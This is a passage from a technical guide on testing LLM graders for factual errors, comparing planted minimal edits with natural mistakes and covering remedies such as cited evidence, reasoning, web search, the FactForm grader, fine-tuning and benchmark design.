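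When the grader has a source, it should also cite the passage behind each complaint. Citing passages reduced false alarms in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. But the tests on stored notes showed that a citation doesn't prove the grader compared every detail.

False complaints do particular harm when another model acts on them. In an experiment on following instructions, a model's first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them using complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. A builder should discard complaints that fail the quotation check before passing the rest on.

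### Allow reasoning

Reasoning can help a grader that knows a fact but doesn't use it. Qiu and colleagues ran five Qwen3 models on HaluCheck with reasoning on and off. On average, the models located false details more accurately and corrected them more often with reasoning on. One text said that a Samsung television service ran on webOS. With reasoning on, one model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. Another text put the Central European University in "Prague, Hungary", an error a reader can notice without knowing anything about the university.

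These are selected successes. As a side effect, reasoning led the models to flag more passages about invented subjects and answer "uncertain" less often. A builder who sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore send fewer, whether or not the model's new confidence was justified.

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and it doesn't guarantee that the grader will follow a reference answer. Lee and colleagues found that graders often don't follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. A builder who turns reasoning on should therefore still test the grader on a few such references.

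### Allow web search

A grader with no source text can search for one. Search improved detection, localisation and correction for the Qwen3 models on HaluCheck, and usually helped more than reasoning did. Weaker models gained most but could still do worse than the best models did without search. Qiu and colleagues attribute this gap to incomplete or poorly matched search results and to weaker models' difficulty in using them.

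A page with a factual error can cause both kinds of grading error. If it gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, a grader that relies on it will accept the edited sentence and reject the true one. Finding a correct page as well doesn't solve the problem, because the grader then has to choose which page to use.

Hu and colleagues measured how badly models handle such conflicts. They gave models fixed sets of pages for 144 questions about changing facts. Every set contained the correct evidence along with other pages, including false ones made with minimal edits.

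| Pages supplied to GPT-5.4 mini | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% |
| Correct evidence and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated and off-topic pages added | 55.6% |
| Republished and fabricated pages also added, addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The republished pages repeated old claims under new dates. Such pages mislead models because models judge a page partly by its date and web address. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the content, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and deceptive pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

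Adding a step that asked models to judge each page's relevance and reliability helped some of them. With the pages' addresses hidden, it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 43.1% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 34.7% to 43.1% for Qwen3.8-27B. For GLM-4.7-Flash, however, accuracy fell from 28.6% to 18.9%. The models were answering questions rather than grading, and most real searches return fewer deceptive pages. But a grader also has to choose between conflicting pages, so its builder should save the pages the grader used and check them when it makes a mistake.

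The wording of the search query can also bias the results. A search for "Marie Curie born Kraków" is more likely to find pages that connect her with Kraków than a search for "Marie Curie birthplace". Writing the query from the question alone avoids this bias.

### State what one wrong fact costs

Some graders identify an error but leave the score unchanged because nothing in the prompt requires a deduction. In the EURECOM rubric, one wrong date could fit the description of a 4 ("very minor omissions or imprecisions") or a 3 ("some inaccuracies").

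A clearer rule would deduct two points from ten for each false name, date, place or number, and give zero if the fact the question asks about is wrong. The grader can list the errors and a program can subtract the points, so that fluent answers don't get smaller deductions. The rule also increases the points lost to false complaints. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, a correct answer with 20 claims gets 0.4 false complaints on average and loses 0.8 points.

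The rule should distinguish the fact the question asks about from incidental details. If the question asks where Curie was born, the answer "Warsaw, in 1869" gives the right place but the wrong year. A quiz grader might reasonably ignore the error, but a fact checker should not.

### Fact-grounded grading of short answers

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) combined several of these remedies in FactForm, a grader for short answers presented in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They were mainly concerned that reference lists are often incomplete or out of date. One list gave Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, so judges that followed it rejected the correct answer, Columbus.

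FactForm works in three steps:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, then turns the retrieved passages into a short factual note. If the passages don't settle the question, the note is left out.
2. A judge reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a fixed form. The form covers whether the answer commits to one candidate, how that candidate compares with the references, and, if it doesn't match, whether the note supports it. The judge uses its own knowledge only when the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't help.
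3. A program converts the form into a score.

| Result on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| Matches a reference, or the note supports it | 1 |
| Less precise than the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Gives only some of the requested items, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Differs from the references, no help from the note | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the judge thinks it correct, is unsure or thinks it incorrect |
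| Offers several candidates without choosing | 0.25 |
| The note contradicts it, or there is no real answer | 0 |

The program multiplies the form score by 0.25 if the answer contains a material error, meaning a false statement about the very thing asked. The final score is 0.9B + 0.1h, where B is the form score after any penalty and h is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is correct.

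Suppose the question is who shared the 1903 physics prize with Marie Curie, and the answer is "Pierre Curie and Henri Poincaré". If the judge counts Pierre Curie as a match and marks Poincaré as a material error, B is 0.25. With h at 0.1, the final score is 0.235.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers from five question-answering systems. People checked the facts behind 400 of them and judged 272 correct and 112 incorrect. The next table shows each grader's average score for incorrect answers and the average amount by which its scores for correct answers fell below 1. Balanced error is the mean of these two numbers. The judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash throughout.

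| Grader | Score given to wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| The same judge with references and the note | about 0.006 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Five-point judge with references | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error because it rejected fewer correct answers. It caught wrong answers no better than the five-point judge and less well than the yes-or-no judge. Adding a factual note to the yes-or-no judge cut the credit for wrong answers to about 0.006, calculated from the published balanced error and shortfall. That estimate is rough because only 112 checked answers were wrong, but it suggests that a strict judge with a factual note is the better choice when swapped facts are the main concern.

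Removing the material-error penalty raised FactForm's balanced error only slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083. The penalty might matter more in longer answers, where a correct main answer often comes with other claims.

Wrong notes can also mislead FactForm. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, the reference answer was 8. But a loosely worded note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and FactForm scored the wrong answer, 9, at 0.98.

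The advantage also depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error on the answers that all the graders scored was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the reference-only judges. The differences were within the margin of error. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, against $0.0008 for an ordinary judge. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost may not be worthwhile when references are complete and current.

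### Train on minimal pairs

Training the grader takes more work than the other repairs, and it makes a narrow improvement easier to mistake for a general one. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on material from HaluCheck. They used separate training sets for Chinese texts, English texts and English records of AI agents, each with 2,500 correct and 2,500 false examples. The trained models improved at detecting, locating and correcting errors on HaluCheck's test set. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and agent records.

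The training and test texts had no facts in common, so the models can't have improved by memorising the answers. They may have learned to check details more carefully. They may also have learned to recognise traces of editing, since the same three language models produced the false texts in both sets.

One measurement, perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model), fits the second explanation. The false English texts had an average perplexity of 12.14, compared with 11.05 for the true ones, while in Chinese the figures were almost equal (16.74 and 16.67). The edits therefore left a larger statistical trace in English, and training on English transferred worse. With only two languages, this could easily be a coincidence.

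Training on artificial errors can work well. Gharsallah and colleagues describe MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model that was trained on such errors and matched GPT-4's accuracy at checking claims against documents, at about a four-hundredth of the cost. But they also cite evidence that adding sentences with no content can inflate its scores. For embedding models, training on edited texts can damage other abilities, as it did for FOF-80M.

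Anyone training a grader should use edits from several models and people, mix in correct texts with the same formatting, and include true rewrites. If the grader will have a reference answer, the training set could also include references that contradict the grader's own knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest this as a way to make graders follow the reference, but haven't tested it.

### Re-test with new texts

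A grader that has merely become suspicious will catch more planted errors. A repair can turn a grader like B in the earlier worked example into one like A, which caught more edits but had lower balanced accuracy because of its false alarms. The following procedure guards against mistaking this for progress:

1. Set the standard for success before running the test, such as a gain of five points in balanced accuracy with no more than a two-point rise in false alarms. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 that they tested met the bar.
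2. Make new edits to facts that played no part in diagnosing or repairing the grader. A different person or model should write them. Keep every version of a text out of the training data, including the original.
3. Add a checked control rewrite for each original, and a false version of each rewrite.
4. Run the old and new graders on all the texts with the same evidence, at least twice. Repeated runs show how much of the difference is chance.
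5. Count a catch only if the grader names the planted error. As *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* notes, a grader can easily flag a text for the wrong reason.
6. Compare the graders text by text. If the new one flags 14 control rewrites that the old one accepted and accepts four that the old one flagged, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03, so the rise in false alarms is probably real.
7. If catches and false alarms both rose, adjust the old grader's pass mark until it raises as many false alarms as the new one, then compare their catches on another fresh set. If the old grader now catches just as many errors, the repair has only made the grader stricter.

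## Whether planted edits predict performance on real mistakes

A grader that catches most planted edits may still miss many real mistakes, the ones that models and people make unprompted. Studies so far suggest that planted edits show fairly reliably which of two graders is better, but are a poor guide to how many real mistakes either one will miss.

Researchers plant errors mainly because natural ones are scarce and expensive to label. Qiu and colleagues built HaluCheck from planted errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and different from model to model.

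The exact location of a planted edit is also known, but people often disagree about which words make up a natural error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, measured agreement on 154 English texts in which several people had marked the false words. They scored each person's marks against the majority of the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.65 when they counted shared characters and 0.29 when they required identical boundaries. Even a grader that locates natural errors as well as a person does would therefore get a low localisation score.

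### Errors that models make unprompted

The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* uses questions from real users and answers from nine models. The researchers prompted the models normally for some answers and told them to make subtle factual errors in others. Each test item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the accurate one highest.

The researchers built three versions of the test, with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture of both. Reward models did worst on the natural version. The induced errors aren't minimal edits, since the model wrote the whole answer with the errors in it. They are still relevant here because, like planted edits, they were made on request.

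Other models labeled the answers. GPT-4o sorted them into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. If both models overlook an error, the test can't include it as a wrong answer, so the hardest natural errors are probably missing and the real gap may be larger. But the two models may also have rejected some true answers, which would make the natural version look harder than it is.

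### Newspaper corrections

The largest drop comes from Iwamoto and colleagues, who tested models on planted errors in Nikkei articles and on mistakes that the newspaper had corrected. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On planted errors, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any model tested, 52.0%, with a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8%. On 147 real mistakes, its F1 was 16.9%. When it had to pick out the sentence with the error instead of the word, its F1 was 43.8% on planted errors and 10.6% on real ones.

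The next table shows what the newspaper got wrong in the 234 corrections the team sorted. The last column gives the F1 scores the team published for GPT-5.4, by type of error, on a second set of planted edits made from Japanese articles on the open news site Wikinews.

| Type of error | Printed, and correct | Corrections | F1 on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Washington State, Oregon State | 57 | 43.7% |
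| Whole phrase | Sanctioned Deloitte, criticised KPMG | 30 | Not tested |
| Number with the same number of digits | 30 million yen, 35 million yen | 29 | 37.3% |
| Date | June 2020, June 2021 | 24 | 34.0% |
| Wrong character with the same sound | Two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 | 40.8% |
| Related term | Sales, operating profit | 18 | Not tested |
| Number of digits | 2 tons, 20,000 tons | 15 | 70.2% |
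| Opposite | Employment, unemployment | 14 | 41.2% |
| Unit or period | Per barrel, per gallon | 11 | 57.1% |
| Other word | Proposed a budget, expected to propose it | 9 | Not tested |
| Grammar | "11th 1st", November 1st | 4 | Not tested |

Dates were the hardest type for GPT-5.4 and for a small Qwen model that the team trained on planted errors (16.0%). Most types had only 100 test texts, so the difference between dates and other numbers could be due to chance, but the difference between dates and digit errors is too large to be explained by chance.

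The 147 test cases include only mistakes that replacing words could fix, so whole-phrase errors don't explain the drop on real mistakes. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real corrections require more background knowledge and involve more complex errors. Many of the facts were also details that a model could hardly have learned, such as which characters a manager uses to write a surname, and GPT-5.4 had no access to outside sources.

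The team's analysis of the planted errors supports this explanation. They labelled each error by what a reader would need to detect it. GPT-5.4 did best when the context was enough, as when a company's number of shops "decreased" from 306 to 693. It did much worse when detecting the error required world knowledge, for example when an article about Donald Trump's private banker named Barack Obama instead. Even good general knowledge wouldn't help with some errors, such as a research firm's figure changed from 24% to 31%. The team didn't label the real corrections this way, so we don't know how many of those facts were beyond any model's knowledge.

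Published corrections are also a biased sample of human mistakes. They record errors that the writer and editors let through, so the easiest mistakes to spot are mostly missing. The 16.9% is therefore relevant to a tool that checks articles after editing, but it probably understates how well a tool would do on first drafts. It is also weak evidence about a grader that can see the reporter's notes or a company's accounts.

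People and models also make different mistakes. Errors in digits, units and characters that sound the same account for 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections, but the team found only one such error among 620 false answers from two sets of model output. The comparison is rough because most of those answers came from a set whose builders had induced the errors. Even so, newspaper corrections are a poor test for a grader that will check a chatbot's answers.

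### Errors in summaries

Well before LLM judges were common, researchers noticed that planted errors differed from natural ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared the swaps used to train FactCC with the errors that summarisation models made on two collections of news articles.

On BBC articles, 60% of the errors added information that the article didn't contain. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, only 14% of summaries had an error, and most of these errors garbled an event while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The FactCC procedure rarely produces errors like this, and nearly all of its errors about events came from swapped pronouns.

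Goyal and Durrett then trained small detectors on different kinds of examples and tested them on real summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover different detector designs.

| Training examples | Real errors, CNN and Daily Mail | Real errors, BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Planted swaps | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Unlikely paraphrases by a model | 64–72% | 52–54% |
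| 2,000 BBC summaries labelled by people | 56% (best design) | 66–79% |

Detectors trained on either kind of artificial error scored over 90% on new examples of the same kind, which mostly shows how well they had learned that kind of error. A prompted judge hasn't trained on the test's edits, so its score should drop less on real errors, but the 2021 results can't show how much less.

In the last row of the table, training on real BBC errors gave worse results on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries than training on planted swaps. Real errors from one source can evidently be a poor substitute for real errors from another.

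### Evidence that planted edits are useful

Qiu and colleagues checked whether the models that did well on HaluCheck also did well on natural errors. They ran all fourteen models on 400 texts from three collections of natural errors and on 693 records of AI agents. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the models' results on HaluCheck and their results on the natural errors. A value of 1 means the two sets of results lie on a straight line.

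| Measure | English texts | Chinese texts | English agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share of "uncertain" verdicts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The rank correlation between models' accuracy on planted errors and their accuracy on natural ones was 0.93 for English texts, 0.83 for Chinese texts and 0.44 for agent records. For texts, a model that is much better at detecting planted errors is therefore very likely to be better at detecting natural ones.

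However, a correlation doesn't measure how well graders perform. Suppose three graders catch 90%, 80% and 70% of planted errors and 50%, 40% and 30% of natural ones. The correlation is 1, even though each grader's catch rate is 40 percentage points lower on natural errors than on planted ones. The fourteen models also cover a wide range, from 54% to 85% accuracy on the English texts, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A high correlation across that range doesn't establish that HaluCheck can separate two graders whose scores are two points apart.

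The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only fourteen models. For English texts, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.98 for accuracy and from 0.27 to 0.90 for recall. Tests of planted edits most often report recall, or the catch rate, yet in English planted edits predicted it least well. For accuracy on agent records, the interval includes zero, so HaluCheck gives little basis for predicting it. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the models were independent, but five of the fourteen are Qwen3 models.

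*RewardBench 2* supports the same conclusion. Combining natural and induced errors in different ways changed how hard the test was, but reward models' scores correlated above 0.85 between versions. The researchers therefore used both kinds in the final test, with 213 natural and 269 induced answers.

They also tested whether scores on the whole benchmark predict how well reward models perform in use. When 113 models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, the quality of their choices correlated at 0.87 with their scores. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the best predictor.

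The scores were much worse at predicting how well a reward model would work for training another model. One reward model that scored 72.9 raised the trained model's average on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The second had started from the same base model as the model it trained. A test of factual edits can't detect this kind of problem, so it's worth also running a small training experiment before using a grader as a reward.

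Showing evidence to the grader seems to help with natural errors as well as planted ones. Gharsallah and colleagues describe FELM, a 2023 set of several hundred ChatGPT answers in which people labelled the errors. Graders based on GPT-4 were unreliable on these errors, but retrieved evidence consistently helped. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only the stronger of the models tested.

### Whether swapped names are the hard case

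Much of the work on minimal edits assumes that a swapped name is especially hard to notice because so little of the text changes. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, found that it was the easiest error to recognise. They had GPT-4o plant one error in each of a set of correct answers and dialogue summaries, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and native speakers checked the results. The errors are of three types:

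- An entity error replaces a name with another name.
- A relation error keeps the names but changes how they are connected, or changes an attribute such as a date or quantity.
- A sentence error adds a claim that corresponds to nothing in the original.

The table shows how often two of the models identified the type of error correctly in English.

| Model and text | Entity | Relation | Sentence |
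|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 96.1% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 90.1% | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B, answers | 77.5% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 69.8% | 58.4% | 45.1% |

The order of difficulty was the same for all fourteen models, in every language and on both kinds of text. Under these definitions, changing the date of Curie's first Nobel Prize from 1903 to 1911 is a relation error, so swapped dates aren't in the easiest group even in this study.

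The task was also much easier than ordinary grading. The models were given the original and edited texts side by side, were told that the edited one contained an error, and only had to name its type. A model that detected an added claim but labeled it a relation error got no credit, so the low scores for sentence errors may partly reflect confusion about the labels. GPT-4o may have had a further advantage because it was classifying its own edits.

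These results are compatible with the high miss rates elsewhere because the graders had different information. The table compares results for swapped names, but the measures differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

| Test and model | What the grader saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, GPT-4o | Original and edited answer | Named the error type in 96% of cases |
| FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo | Edited answer and a reference answer | Caught 91% |
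| FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo, plain prompt | Edited answer | Caught 49% |
| Iwamoto and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Edited Wikinews article | F1 of 44% |

Detection also depends on how close the replacement is to the truth, not only on what the grader can see. The Wikinews results for numbers are the clearest evidence, because the model, the prompt and the kind of article were the same. GPT-5.4's F1 was 70.2% for numbers that gained or lost digits, but 37.3% for numbers that kept the same number of digits and 34.0% for dates, where a false year was at most five years off. It's obvious that a giraffe isn't 5.7 km tall, but a grader has to know roughly when Apple presented the first iPhone to reject 2004, and has to know the exact year to reject 2006.

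The evidence on obscure facts is less direct. GPT-4o's near-perfect results on names came from answers to general-knowledge questions, while the Nikkei errors often concerned company officials and business figures. But the tests also differed in whether the grader could see the original. A better experiment would make the same kind of edit to famous and obscure facts and give the grader no source for either.

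Swapped names are therefore hard to catch mainly when the grader works from memory, the fact is obscure and the false name is plausible. A current grader should have little trouble rejecting "Kraków" if the prompt includes "Warsaw" as the reference answer. But a grader that sees only a business article has almost no chance of noticing that a regional manager's surname is misspelled.

### What to include in a test

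A good test combines planted errors with natural ones. *OptArgus* (2026) describes such a test for a different task, in which language models turn optimisation problems into mathematical models. It has clean examples, examples with one planted error each, and 6,292 language-model outputs with no planted errors. Experts gave these outputs only broad labels, because one output can contain several errors that affect each other.

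For a grader that will check a chatbot's answers, a reasonable test could look like this:

| Texts | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted edits, split evenly between famous and obscure facts and between near and distant replacements | 200 | Which grader is better, and what it misses |
| Control rewrites of the same originals | 200 | False alarms caused by wording |
| Answers with an added false claim or a garbled event | 50 | Errors that swaps don't cover |
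| The chatbot's own wrong answers | 100 | The miss rate in use |
| The chatbot's own correct answers | 200 | The false-alarm rate in use |

Testers should make dates a good share of the planted edits and report the results for them separately. If the grader will see a source text, testers can use fewer swaps and more added claims and garbled events. For text written by people, they should include errors in digits and units.

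Natural errors take the most work to collect. With 100 of them, a catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If 14% of outputs contain an error, as in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, people have to check about 700 outputs to find 100 wrong ones. At a 5% error rate, they have to check 2,000. This checking also supplies the correct answers.

People should check a random sample of answers against sources. If the grader selects only the suspicious answers for checking, the errors it overlooks are left out of the test, and its miss rate looks far too low.

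The tester should report planted and natural errors separately. A grader that catches 180 of 200 planted errors and 40 of 100 natural ones has a combined catch rate of 73%, well below its 90% rate on planted errors and far above its 40% rate on natural ones. Belikova and Rykov similarly point out that published scores describe a detector's performance on one test, and aren't directly comparable when the tests differ in their labels, measures or kinds of error.

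The tester can reuse the planted edits for a long time if they stay out of training data, but must replace the natural errors whenever the chatbot moves to a new model, because the new model will make different mistakes.
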